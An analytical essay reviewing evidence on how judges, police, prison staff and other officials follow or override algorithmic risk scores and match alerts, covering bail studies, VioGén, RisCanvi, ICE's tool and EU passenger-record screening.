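How often a judge must be right when departing from a risk score depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. Let N be the harm of releasing someone who then offends, and P the harm of detaining someone who would not have offended. Suppose a judge releases people whom the tool would detain, and a share *q* of these releases are right. Each right release avoids a harm of P, and each wrong one causes a harm of N. The releases do more good than harm if *q* × P is greater than (1 − *q*) × N, which means that *q* must be greater than N / (N + P). By the same reasoning, when a judge detains people whom the tool would release, the share of right decisions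 must be greater than P / (N + P).

| How bad the errors are | Share of releases against the tool that must be right | Share of detentions against the tool that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Wrongful release three times worse | More than 75% | More than 25% |
| Needless detention three times worse | More than 25% | More than 75% |

A judge who cares most about preventing crime can defend overriding a risk score to detain people who would probably not have committed a crime if released, while a judge who cares most about avoiding unnecessary detention would call the same overrides mistakes.

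Researchers can compare the judge and the tool at the same release rate to avoid deciding whether it is worse to release an offender or to detain a harmless person. If both detain the same number of people, each extra offender the judge releases means one more harmless person detained. Whoever makes fewer errors of one kind therefore also makes fewer of the other.

### The missing outcomes

Nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released, so the data lack outcomes for the people the judge thought dangerous. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

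If released, detained people might have behaved differently from released people with the same score, because judges can act on information that the score leaves out. Suppose two men both score 5. The judge releases one, whose employer will vouch for him, and detains the other, who has threatened a witness. Assuming that both pose the same risk is an obvious way to estimate what the detained man would have done if released, but it ignores what the judge knew about them and may make a sensible judge look needlessly harsh.

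Random assignment of judges offers a better way to estimate how defendants would behave if they were all released. If a court assigns cases by rota, every judge gets roughly the same mix of defendants over time. Suppose one judge releases 98% of low-scoring defendants and another releases 80%. The lenient judge releases some of the kind of people the strict judge detains, so the behaviour of those the lenient judge releases shows roughly how the whole group would behave. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the line to 100%. This estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the highest release rate observed.

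### Simulated gains in New York

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct and simulated what would have happened if the court had followed its predictions. Even the most lenient judges detained some defendants, and for these the researchers tried a range of assumptions about U.

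With the model, the court could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while detaining as many people as before, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in this study mostly means failing to appear in court.

The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. A second model, trained to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. This model keeps a judge's habits but drops the variation from case to case, so that variation must have done more harm than good overall.

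Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model's decisions where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing every decision gave better results depended on how much weight one puts on each kind of error.

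Neither study observed a judge who had received the model's advice, so neither can say what judges would have done with it.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who received advice from a risk-scoring tool. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests.

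The judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining. Of the people it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, some because they didn't pay bail.

Judges' discretion to depart from the score mostly made decisions worse. The rate of misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than if the court had released the same number of people in order of their risk scores, starting with the lowest. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Given the margin of error, the second figure could be anywhere from about 40% to well over 90%.

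A judge who detains people the tool would release can do worse than chance, and the low base rate explains much of the difficulty. Only about 14% of these people would go on to miss court or get arrested, so a judge who detained some of them at random would be right about one time in seven. To do better, the judge has to find clues that point to the right people, and a misleading clue can make the choice worse than a random one.

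The researchers also point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. But these are rates per person released, and the judges released only 83% of defendants. Releasing everyone would have freed 17 more people per 100 defendants, while the number who missed court or were arrested would have risen slightly, from about 13 to about 15.

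These judges had little chance to learn anything useful about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, the judge typically asked nothing, and a prosecutor almost never attended. However, the report contained some facts that the tool did not use, such as homelessness and a pretrial officer's warnings. A judge who hears proper argument from both sides might well do better, and this study can't rule that out.

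### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and they did not differ clearly in experience, party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict results in the second half, so luck doesn't explain why some judges did better.

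The better and weaker judges used the recorded facts in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than their model, while the better judges outperformed theirs, so whatever else the better judges considered must have helped.

The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both were signs of higher risk. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance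 to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money.

One test came close to isolating noise in judges' decisions. It looked at how release rates changed after the occasional case in which a defendant had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release before trial. Such a case is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, but over the following four shifts the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

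A ban on overrides would have improved the decisions of most of these judges and worsened those of the best. A court would struggle to apply different rules to different judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones a ban would help.

### The first randomised trial

None of these studies compares judges who have a tool with judges who don't. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first field trial to do so, using the PSA. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) reports that the trial lasted two and a half years and that the court received a PSA for half of the eligible defendants.

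Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The judge could order cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. A local formula turned the PSA's scores and other information into a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers could calculate that recommendation even when the judge never saw it:

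| What the judge did | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond where the formula gave cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where the formula gave a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 75% when they had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the 70% figure as the rate at which judges followed the PSA. Most of the agreement would have happened without the recommendation, which on balance changed about one decision in eighteen.

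The trial's design avoids much of the selective labels problem. It assigned PSAs to cases at random, so the groups with and without a PSA should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. If the advice leads to three more signature bonds per 100 cases for people who then do not offend, three fewer people who would not have offended must have received cash bail. Researchers can count false negatives directly, because those people received signature bonds and were then arrested. They can therefore measure how the advice changes each kind of error without knowing the total number of errors.

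Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. They also found no clear improvement in how often the judge was right to depart from a recommendation when the judge could see it.

The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. If the judge had followed every recommendation, there would have been more needless cash bail, with no clear change in false negatives (signature bonds followed by a new arrest). In the published version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone does better than the tool alone if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data don't show that either does better. Llama 3, an older language model, was also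 harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

These results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers call them an illustration of their method. A sample of this size could miss a small improvement. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, and seeing it in half the cases may have influenced decisions in the other half. That would make the advice look less effective than it was, although the researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this influence.

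### Why the simulations and the trial seem to disagree

Kleinberg's simulation promised large gains and the Dane County trial found none. They tested different tools and made different comparisons:

| Study | Tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine-learning model built for the study | Judges against the model alone |
| Angelova and colleagues | City's own points system | Judges with the tool against the tool alone |
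| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA with a local formula | Judge with the tool against the judge without it |

The machine-learning model may have been better than the PSA, but the mid-Atlantic study suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In that city, a similar model improved on the simple points system by only 0.4 percentage points of misconduct, much less than the 2.4-percentage-point gap between the points system and the judges.

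Thresholds explain part of the disagreement over how well a tool would do alone. In Dane County the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Following the formula would therefore have increased cash bail, and much of the increase would have fallen on people who would not have offended. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by adjusting the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate. The PSA might rank Dane County's defendants as well as the judge does and still recommend too much cash bail, because the county set the threshold too low.

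The larger reason is that even accurate advice can reduce errors only when it changes a decision for the better. In the trial, the advice changed few decisions and did not clearly improve the ones it changed. It is quite possible that neither giving judges a tool nor letting them override it helps.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), participants who received a tool's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but still less accurate than the tool. In another laboratory study, participants changed their own prediction after seeing the tool's in only 7% of cases. Laboratory participants usually get a list of relevant facts, so they have less irrelevant information to ignore than a judge does, and no information that the tool lacks (U) to discover.

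A review of 22 observational studies of real courts found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that a sentencing tool's influence on judges in Virginia faded over time. This is evidence against the fear that judges gradually develop automation bias, at least with this kind of tool.

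Advice can also influence a judge without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say that release was the official recommendation. Measuring only the tool's predictive accuracy would not reveal this effect.

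### Racial disparity in overrides

A judge's discretion can create a racial gap in detention where the tool's recommendations have none. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants who all pose the same risk, and the judge overrides it to detain 15 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted when judges departed from the sentencing tool, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the cause may be judges' bias against people outside their own group. Unrecorded differences between cases might explain some of the disparity, but defendants can't challenge them without a record.

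In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Only about a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap in release rates than the tool would have. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps, which suggests that the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy to treat people more equally.

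Removing judges' discretion can also harm non-white defendants. In Dane County, following every PSA recommendation would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail on non-white defendants, so the judge's departures protected some of them. Kleinberg's model, by contrast, could have reduced both racial disparities and crime. In Green and Chen's experiment, advice lowered false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. The effect of an override on racial equality depends on both the judge and the tool.

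The records that researchers use to judge accuracy may be skewed. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that data on new arrests magnify racial disparities instead of measuring risk. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a judge who releases a Black defendant against the tool's advice is more likely to look wrong afterwards, even if the defendant behaved no worse than anyone else.

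Missed hearings are a less skewed measure than arrests because they don't depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, so skewed arrest data can't be the main reason that most of the judges they studied did badly. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find that models like COMPAS make the racial bias in their data worse, so a judge who always agrees with such a tool is not necessarily treating people equally.

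### Judges with other aims

Judges may reply that predicting behaviour is only part of their job. This is a strong reply at sentencing, because the law usually lets a judge consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Youth often raises a risk score, for example, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison, knowing that he is quite likely to reoffend, has not misjudged the risk.

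In Virginia, age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges departed from the tool. Some of those departures may have been deliberate mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool's advice on whom to keep out of prison would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same score. The result would fit the legislature's main aim in adopting the tool, to keep low-risk people out of prison.

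The argument that judges have other goals is weaker for decisions made before trial. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest. Some judges might still have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They found that 91% of judges did worse than the tool, almost the same share as before. To check whether judges were favouring particular kinds of defendant, they also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

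These checks can't exclude every other motive. A judge may want to avoid blame, for example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. These judges seem to have had an aim other than prediction, but winning an election is not a lawful reason to keep someone in jail.

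## Officials who rarely depart from a score

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected their tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. Spanish police and Catalan prison staff reportedly reject theirs in about 5%. The police and prison staff may usually agree with their tools, so the lower rate doesn't show that they have stopped thinking for themselves.

### Bias, trust and aversion

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that officials can make when they accept a system's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In a commission error, an official acts on a wrong output despite information that contradicts it. A prison official might refuse a man parole because of a high rating, although his file shows that somebody entered another prisoner's conviction. In an omission error, an official fails to act because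 the system raised no flag. A police officer might send a woman home without protection because her score is low, although she has just described a threat that the form doesn't ask about.

An official who checks each file, or who has good evidence that the tool predicts better than people do, may be right to accept nearly every output. To an observer, this justified trust can look the same as unjustified trust.

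Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with answers that can be checked, such as monitoring cockpit instruments, and algorithm aversion in tasks that involve predicting what people will do. That pattern suggests that officials who receive risk scores would tend to ignore them, which makes 95% agreement more surprising.

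Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Suppose a tool rates two men as high risk, and an official accepts the rating for the one who is an immigrant but looks for reasons to doubt the other. The official's overall agreement rate would look normal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In one, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants, who took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm and may have been more cautious as a result. None of the experiments found automation bias.

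### Why agreement proves little

Two officers with the same agreement rate can end up with different numbers of errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and each officer accepts 95 of its outputs. If one rejects five wrong outputs and the other rejects five correct ones, the first is left with five errors and the second with 15.

Officials who rarely depart from a score might have made many of the same decisions without it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen it. Following wrong outputs as readily as right ones would be a more direct sign of bias toward the tool.

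The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi, Spain's two best-known risk tools, to disregard their own judgement. That may be true, but the figures critics usually cite are agreement rates.

### VioGén: officers may only raise the level

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer talks to the woman, checks other sources where possible and fills in a form. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level.

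Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases, a figure that Eticas, an algorithm auditor, took from a 2014 study. Officials still gave a similar figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star.

The rules account for some of this agreement. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but couldn't override it.

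A new version, VioGén-2, came into use under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025. The instruction says that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. But officers can still only raise the risk level, and only because of signs that the form's questions don't capture. The instruction also abolishes the lowest of the five old levels, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious assaults. This leaves low, medium, high and extreme.

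Officers have some discretion in the other direction, though it doesn't count as an override. They may close a low-risk case if no criminal court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first contact the woman and reassess the risk.

Raising a case's risk level creates more work, because each level has compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment: 60 or 90 days for low risk, 30 for medium, seven for high and three for extreme. An officer who raises a case from medium to high therefore commits the unit to about four times as many assessments. Eticas cites a researcher who observed that officers relied on the scores more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no figures.

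The Star reports that a judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. The tool underestimated the danger to these 55 women, but their deaths don't show that an officer ignored a warning sign.

Most cases receive low ratings, so many deaths will occur among them even if the ratings have some value. In 2021 the two lowest levels contained 87% of active cases. If the share was roughly the same in the years of the killings, the other 13% of cases accounted for 44% of the deaths reviewed. To identify automation bias, investigators would have to find out whether the officer in each case knew something alarming that the form left out.

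### RisCanvi: disagreement before the score

Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi software since 2009 to estimate several risks, including reoffending and breaking the terms of temporary release. Staff normally interview each prisoner every six months. They answer 10 questions about most prisoners and 43 about violent offenders and others who need a full assessment. The software then produces a rating of low, medium or high.

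About 100 staff known as validators set the final risk level, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that their decision matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* likewise found that validators changed the algorithm's level in fewer than 5% of cases. Neither account mentions a rule like VioGén's that stops validators from lowering a level.

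Some of this agreement may arise because staff adjust their answers to get the score they want. Portela, Castillo and colleagues held discussion groups that included professionals who use RisCanvi, described in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024). Some said they would "compensate" for a higher rating on one item with a lower rating on another, so that the final score matched their own view of the prisoner. A count of overrides would record this as agreement, even though the official had in effect overruled the formula. VioGén officers fill in the form themselves, so they could do the same, and it would be their only way to lower a risk level.

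Staff who openly disagree with the tool may also lose some influence. Psychologists in the groups worried that judges might discard their professional reports in favour of the tool's result.

Some evidence suggests that trust in the tool is justified. Portela and colleagues asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then let them revise their answers after seeing the output of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Prison professionals and criminology students changed their answers in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for data scientists. In one group of professionals who saw the risk as a percentage, moving towards the tool's predictions improved their ranking of prisoners by risk, raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.77. However, the groups were small, and each person assessed only 11 cases after a short practice.

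Castillo Ocaranza, who worked on that study, describes the Catalan tool as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If that is right, validators who defer to it lose little accuracy and treat prisoners less harshly.

There is less reason to trust the real ratings. AlgorithmWatch cites a researcher who found that more than four in five predictions of reoffending in official data published in 2014 were wrong. A validator who accepted all of these predictions would have made many commission errors. The department later adjusted the thresholds.

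A more recent audit by the Departament de Justícia found that the thresholds now keep false positives low but produce many false negatives. On the full assessment, about 10% of people who did not reoffend violently had a high rating for violent reoffending, but 72% of those who did reoffend violently had a lower rating. A validator who accepts low ratings will usually be right, because most prisoners don't commit another violent crime, but will still miss most of those who do.

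### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

The American immigration agency ICE uses its Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people or release them. An officer may depart from the recommendation in either direction and must document the decision.

Early figures do not fit the picture of officials who seldom override. Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish (2018), in *Objectivity and accountability in migration control using risk assessment tools*, analysed 585 assessments made in the Baltimore area between March and July 2013:

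| Tool's recommendation | Released | Detained, bond allowed | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Detain, bond allowed | 20 | 48 | 42 |
| Detain without bond | 34 | 1 | 311 |
| None: supervisor to decide | 51 | 23 | 50 |

Supervisors departed from the tool's recommendation in 101 of the 461 cases where it made one (22%), slightly more often than the mid-Atlantic judges did. They were more lenient than the tool in 55 of those 101 cases and harsher in 46.

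Dekkers and colleagues also say that 43% of all decisions were not based on a recommendation, but they got that figure by adding percentages of two different totals. The correct figure from their table is 38%.

The tool almost never recommended release. Supervisors released 106 people without bond, but the tool had recommended this for only one of them. *Automated decision making and deportation* (Tian, McFarland and Guo, 2025) cites earlier legal research that also found the tool consistently favoured detention. A supervisor who usually agreed with the tool was therefore detaining most people. Supervisors may have had no choice in some of these cases, because federal law makes detention mandatory for certain groups.

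In 2017 ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make, so the tool could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action filed in New York in 2020, detainees argued that the local ICE office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. The office had released about 47% of the people whom the tool rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3% from June 2017 to September 2019. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the detainees were likely to show that the office had denied them the individual assessment the law requires.

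Changes made by the agency explain this collapse better than automation bias does. The agency changed the tool, and the detainees' evidence suggested that it changed its policy too. An officer who wanted to release someone would have had to go against the office's practice. Nothing suggests that New York's officers became more gullible in the summer of 2017.

### What overrides do to accuracy in probation

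Evidence from probation bears more directly on whether professionals should override scores more often. Thomas Cohen and colleagues (2016) studied American federal probation officers, who may change the supervision level that a risk tool assigns. The officers did so for roughly one person in ten, nearly always to raise the level, and often because the person had committed a sexual offence. The people whose level they raised were later rearrested at rates closer to those of the original level than of the new one, so the overrides made the classification less accurate.

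Stephen Wormith and colleagues (2012) also found that staff in Ontario used overrides more for sexual offenders, and that the adjusted ratings predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

Officers can reasonably defend these overrides. A new sexual offence would be so serious that an officer may want closer supervision even when one is unlikely, and closer supervision may prevent some offences. But if the purpose of an override is to improve the prediction, these studies suggest that a low override rate can be good.

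### Officials who do resist

The Dutch border police, the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, use a camera system called Amigo-boras on motorways near Belgium and Germany. The software compares passing vehicles with risk profiles. An officer at a screen checks each hit and passes it to colleagues at the roadside, who decide whether to stop the vehicle.

Dekkers and colleagues draw on about 800 hours of observation with these patrols between 2013 and 2015. Of the 330 stops the observers recorded, only 10 followed a camera hit. The patrols did not always use the system, and a list of stops leaves out hits that officers ignored, so these figures don't show how often officers agreed with the system.

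The officers had a low opinion of the system. They said it flagged families on holiday and elderly people, because in practice it recognised little more than the country on the number plate. They preferred to judge the vehicle, its occupants and their behaviour for themselves. This would count as algorithm aversion only if the cameras were better than the officers at finding smugglers or irregular migrants.

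The force kept hits and the results of stops in separate databases, so nobody could check one against the other. An officer could therefore ignore a hit with little personal risk. The separation could also hide selective adherence. If an officer waved through a flagged pensioner and stopped a flagged young man, nobody could tell whether the officer had relied on experience or a stereotype.

Stronger evidence of resistance comes from another field, child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the staff a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. The highest-risk reports were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

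A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and could then check whether staff had followed wrong ones as readily as right ones. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest.

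The staff did take the tool into account. Investigations of reports that truly belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But in many cases the staff seem to have noticed that the score did not fit what they knew. They could hear the caller and look up the county's records, which often contained the correct information, and they had learned to do the job without a score.

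In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have shown, so the results don't cover correctly calculated scores that misjudge a child's danger. Most of the errors were also small. Staff still investigated more than half of the reports that had the label by mistake, compared with about 45% of reports overall, though many of the mislabelled reports probably deserved a fairly high score anyway.

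### Why some officials depart more than others

Four differences between these jobs might explain why some officials depart from a tool more than others: independence from the agency, time, fear of blame and knowledge that the tool lacks. The figures count different things, so only large gaps between them mean much:

| Officials | How often they depart | Employed by the agency using the tool? | What they know beyond the score |
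|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén police | About 5%, upwards only | Yes | Interview, much of it already in the form |
| RisCanvi validators | Under 5% | Yes | Colleagues' assessments, much of them already in the form |
| ICE supervisors, Baltimore | 22% | Yes | Not reported |
| Allegheny hotline staff | 34% of "mandatory" labels | Yes | The call and county records |
| Mid-Atlantic judges | 18% | No | Written report with facts the tool did not use |

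Independence can't be the whole explanation. ICE supervisors and hotline staff worked for the agencies that used the tools, yet they departed from them at least as often as the judges did. Independence may matter more when an agency changes its policy. ICE's New York office cut the share of low-risk people it released from 47% to 3%, and an administrator probably couldn't get the same result from 62 judges.

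Differences in available time don't explain the differences between jobs either. The judges held hearings of less than five minutes and departed from the score in 18% of cases, while Catalan staff assess prisoners on a six-month cycle and depart in under 5%. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people rely on tools more, so officers at a busy police station may well accept more scores than those at a quiet one. That could explain differences between shifts in the same job, but not the gap between police officers and judges.

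Fear of blame is harder to test because it can push an official either way. An officer who leaves a woman's level at low and later learns of her death can say that the system produced the rating. The same fear might lead another officer to raise the level just in case. It could therefore explain both why VioGén officers seldom raise levels and why probation officers mostly raise them.

A theory that fits both results needs a test in which the blame changes while the tool stays the same. Elections provided such a test for bail judges, who followed more recommendations to detain just before a vote. The figures for VioGén and RisCanvi don't allow a comparable test.

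Officials' access to facts outside the score best fits the pattern of departures. VioGén officers enter much of what the woman says into the form, so the score already reflects it, and the rules allow an increase only for what the form leaves out. The hotline staff, by contrast, heard a call that the tool did not use, and the Dutch officers could see who was in the car. ICE fits the pattern less well, since supervisors departed from its tool in 22% of cases even though it already counted factors such as community support and criminal history.

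This explanation is also hard to separate from the "compensation" that RisCanvi staff described. People who supply the answers have less need to override the result, either because the score already reflects what they know or because they have adjusted the answers until the score matches their judgment. Some may also defer to the score. Override counts don't show which of these happened, but comparing the completed forms with the interview notes might.

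## Checking a match: faces and passenger records

Verifying a match means establishing a fact that already exists, such as whether the traveller at the desk is the woman on the watchlist. A risk score is a prediction, so nobody can say on the day whether an official was right to reject it. Sometimes a date of birth settles a match in seconds. Verification can still be difficult, because false matches reach an official only if they resemble true ones, and they may make up most of the matches the official sees.

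### From 119 matches to 28

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport and 20 of them are on a watchlist. The system finds 95% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 19 people on the list, misses one and wrongly flags about 100 others. An officer who believed all 119 matches would be wrong in 84% of cases.

If a reviewer then rejects 90% of the false matches and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, about 18 true and 10 false matches remain. This is a large improvement because 90 fewer people have to explain themselves to the police, although one more person on the list is missed. Even so, 10 of the 28 matches the reviewer confirms are false.

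The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Reviewer | False matches rejected | True matches rejected | True left | False left | Confirmed matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Hurried | 50% | 5% | 18 | 50 | 27% |
| The one above | 90% | 5% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Very skilled | 99% | 5% | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Doubts nearly everything | 99% | 40% | 11 | 1 | 92% |

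The last reviewer's confirmations are almost as reliable as the skilled one's, but nine of the 20 listed people get through.

Before review, there are 19 true matches for every 100 false ones. Review multiplies that ratio by the share of true matches the reviewer keeps, divided by the share of false matches the reviewer keeps. The reviewer here keeps 95% of true matches and 10% of false ones, which multiplies the ratio by 9.5 and gives about 1.8 true matches for each false one. Rejecting 99% of false matches would raise the multiplier to 95, while keeping every true match but still 10% of the false ones would raise it only to 10.

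The share of travellers who are on the list matters as much as the reviewer does. If only two of the 100,000 travellers were on the list, the same reviewer would confirm about two true matches and ten false ones, so most confirmed matches would be wrong.

According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the Metropolitan Police reported a single false alert from almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, south London. The force had not released its full evaluation, so Statewatch, a civil liberties group, could not verify the figure. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 travellers would produce a false match only about one time in five. With software this accurate, the reviewer would have almost no false matches to correct but would still wrongly reject about one true match in each crowd.

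All this assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate whatever matches the software sends, which is probably false. Good software's errors are more likely to be real lookalikes, which are harder to reject than the obvious mismatches that poor software flags.

### Passenger records in the EU

Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state, the Passenger Information Unit, 24 to 48 hours before departure. The data include the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal study from the University of Groningen, describes what happens next:

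1. Software compares each booking with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria the unit has set in advance. A criterion might pick out a ticket bought with a card that traffickers have used, or luggage that doesn't suit the trip.
2. If there is a hit, someone in the unit reviews it individually.
3. If the hit survives, the unit passes it to the police or another authority, which decides what to do about the passenger.

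Many hits at the first stage are clerical. *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021) explains that similarly spelled names trigger them and that airline data often lack a date of birth, which would most easily tell two people apart. The German system produced 78,179 such hits in 2020, about 214 a day, and the federal police and customs investigators lent staff to help sort them.

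The main ruling on this procedure is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, which arose from a challenge by a Belgian human rights association. According to European Commission figures given to the Court for 2018 and 2019, reviewers who checked each match individually found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified. The proportion of false matches at the invented airport is almost the same, at 100 in 119.

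That figure is based on the reviewers' own decisions, so any true hit they wrongly rejected counts as a software error, and any false hit they accepted is left out. The airport's reviewer rejects 91 of 119 matches, or 76%, although 84% are false. The real share of false hits in the EU could likewise be higher than the share that staff rejected, and the figure does not show how accurate the staff were.

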